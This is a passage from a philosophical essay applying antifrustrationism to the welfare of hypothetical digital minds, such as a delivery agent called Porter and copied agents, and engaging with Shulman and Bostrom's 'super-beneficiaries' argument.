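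The result is different if a thousand copies divide one hospital's work, each taking ten of Porter's 10,000 goals. The total expected loss is still 100. But if the failures are independent, each copy has about a 90 per cent chance of achieving all its goals, so around 904 copies would have perfect lives and 96 would not. One long-running agent is almost certain to have a life that is worse than nothing, while most of the short-lived copies have lives that are neither better nor worse than nothing. Dividing the work improves the typical life without reducing the total frustration in the world, so a designer who judged her agents only by how many had flawless records would be misled.

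The third possibility is the worst on antifrustrationism. If all thousand copies want the same 10,000 deliveries, each of the 100 failures frustrates a thousand preferences, and the total is −100,000 for work that one agent could have done. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If it is the same person, perhaps the copies share a single preference for each delivery and the loss is only 100. There is no settled way to count copies, so it would be safer not to give them duplicate goals.

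### Minds that could gain enormously

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which gain more well-being from a given amount of resources than any human could. Such minds might be cheap to run and think thousands of times faster than we do, so each could experience many years of life in one calendar year. On theories that equate well-being with satisfied preferences, a designer could produce well-being even more easily by giving the minds preferences that are trivial to satisfy. A mind might want there to be at least fourteen stars, or want somebody to press a certain red button at least once.

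A million minds that each have ten such wishes of strength 1 are worth +10 million on the symmetric view once they exist and somebody has pressed the buttons, and 0 on antifrustrationism. Some philosophers count only reasonable preferences, or only those that a person endorses on reflection. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that these restrictions would be much of an obstacle, since a designer could give the minds easily satisfied wishes for love, knowledge and achievement, and have them endorse those wishes. Neither restriction changes the antifrustrationist total, because satisfied wishes add 0, however many or admirable they are.

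The two authors therefore largely assume an answer to whether minds of this kind would be a gain by existing. They mention views like the Procreation Asymmetry, but most of those views would give no reason to object to Porter's life if it came to +9,800, whereas under antifrustrationism none of its 9,900 successes can make up for a failure.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse two ways of outweighing human interests. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be an individual that is unusually good at turning resources into well-being, but the ease of copying shows only that digital minds could collectively gain a great deal. The no-gain claim is about what existing does for one individual, so a trillion copies can't refute it unless at least one of them is better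 off for existing. The red-button mind alone would be a counterexample if having its button pressed were at all good for it.

The disagreement is much smaller once the minds exist. For a fixed set of preferences, the two views rank outcomes the same way, so both support pressing the button, and both support giving resources to a mind with large unmet needs if nobody else needs them more. But Shulman and Bostrom worry that super-beneficiaries might have a claim to nearly everything we own, partly because they would benefit from being given more and more to enjoy. An antifrustrationist would see no benefit in giving a mind new wants in order to satisfy them, and the red-button mind would need very little from us.

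Comparing Irena's desires with Marta's is difficult, and Shulman and Bostrom note that this difficulty extends to digital minds. So we can't infer from −100 and −1 that Porter's life is a hundred times worse than Marta's.

### Does antifrustrationism reward wanting little?

A critic may say that a theory that ranks the lamp agent above Porter encourages engineers to build minds with only a few easy wishes. If there is any chance of failure, a mind with no wishes seems even better on such a theory. Porter's limited goals, conditional goals and lack of a wish to continue all bring it nearer to zero by giving it less to be disappointed about, and we would be appalled by a parent who raised a child on those principles.

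On antifrustrationism, neither agent's existence is a gain in itself, though Porter's counts as worse than the lamp agent's. The lamp agent scores 0, the same as if nobody had built it, so the theory gives no reason to create many contented agents like it. A reason to build an agent has to come from what it does for others, as with Clara and her parents, and Porter does more for others. If its deliveries spare patients more than 100 units of frustration, the world is better with Porter than with the lamp agent.

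The symmetric view has its own problem, which is that trivial wishes can turn a negative total positive. An agent with 10,000 goals and a 46 per cent success rate comes to −800. If its designer gave it 10,000 separate, satisfied wishes about the number of stars, its life would come to +9,200, even if its work stayed just as unreliable. The neighbour's spinach raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Oesterheld has a similar worry about his own formula, that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate comparisons between worlds. Antifrustrationism avoids the problem with trivial satisfactions, but not with trivial frustrations. A billion tiny agents that each wanted a fifteenth star in a sky of fourteen would come to −1 billion.

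The comparison with raising a child is also a weaker objection than it sounds. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is objectionable to engineer a digital mind's preferences in detail, and they mention two ways this differs from engineering a child's. A child has a natural course of development that parents could leave alone, while a programmer may have to choose some preferences. And a child shaped to want little might have deeper inclinations that her upbringing thwarts, while a designer might be able to build a mind without that conflict. Antifrustrationism would count those thwarted inclinations against the child's life, so it implies that her parents have wronged her if they have left her with wishes she can neither satisfy nor admit to.

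These replies leave the critic with the plainest version of her complaint, which is that Porter had a fuller life than the lamp agent and that this was good for Porter. This is less compelling than the same complaint on Marta's behalf. Marta's satisfied desires came with a marriage, a vocation and sixty years of friendship. Porter has only a long list of completed deliveries, and many people will not be inclined to say that it gained from them. An antifrustrationist can cite this as evidence that the friendship and the marriage impressed us in Marta's case, and not the satisfaction of desires as such. But people may feel nothing on Porter's behalf simply because they don't believe that anything matters to it, and in that case they should be just as unmoved by its hundred failures.
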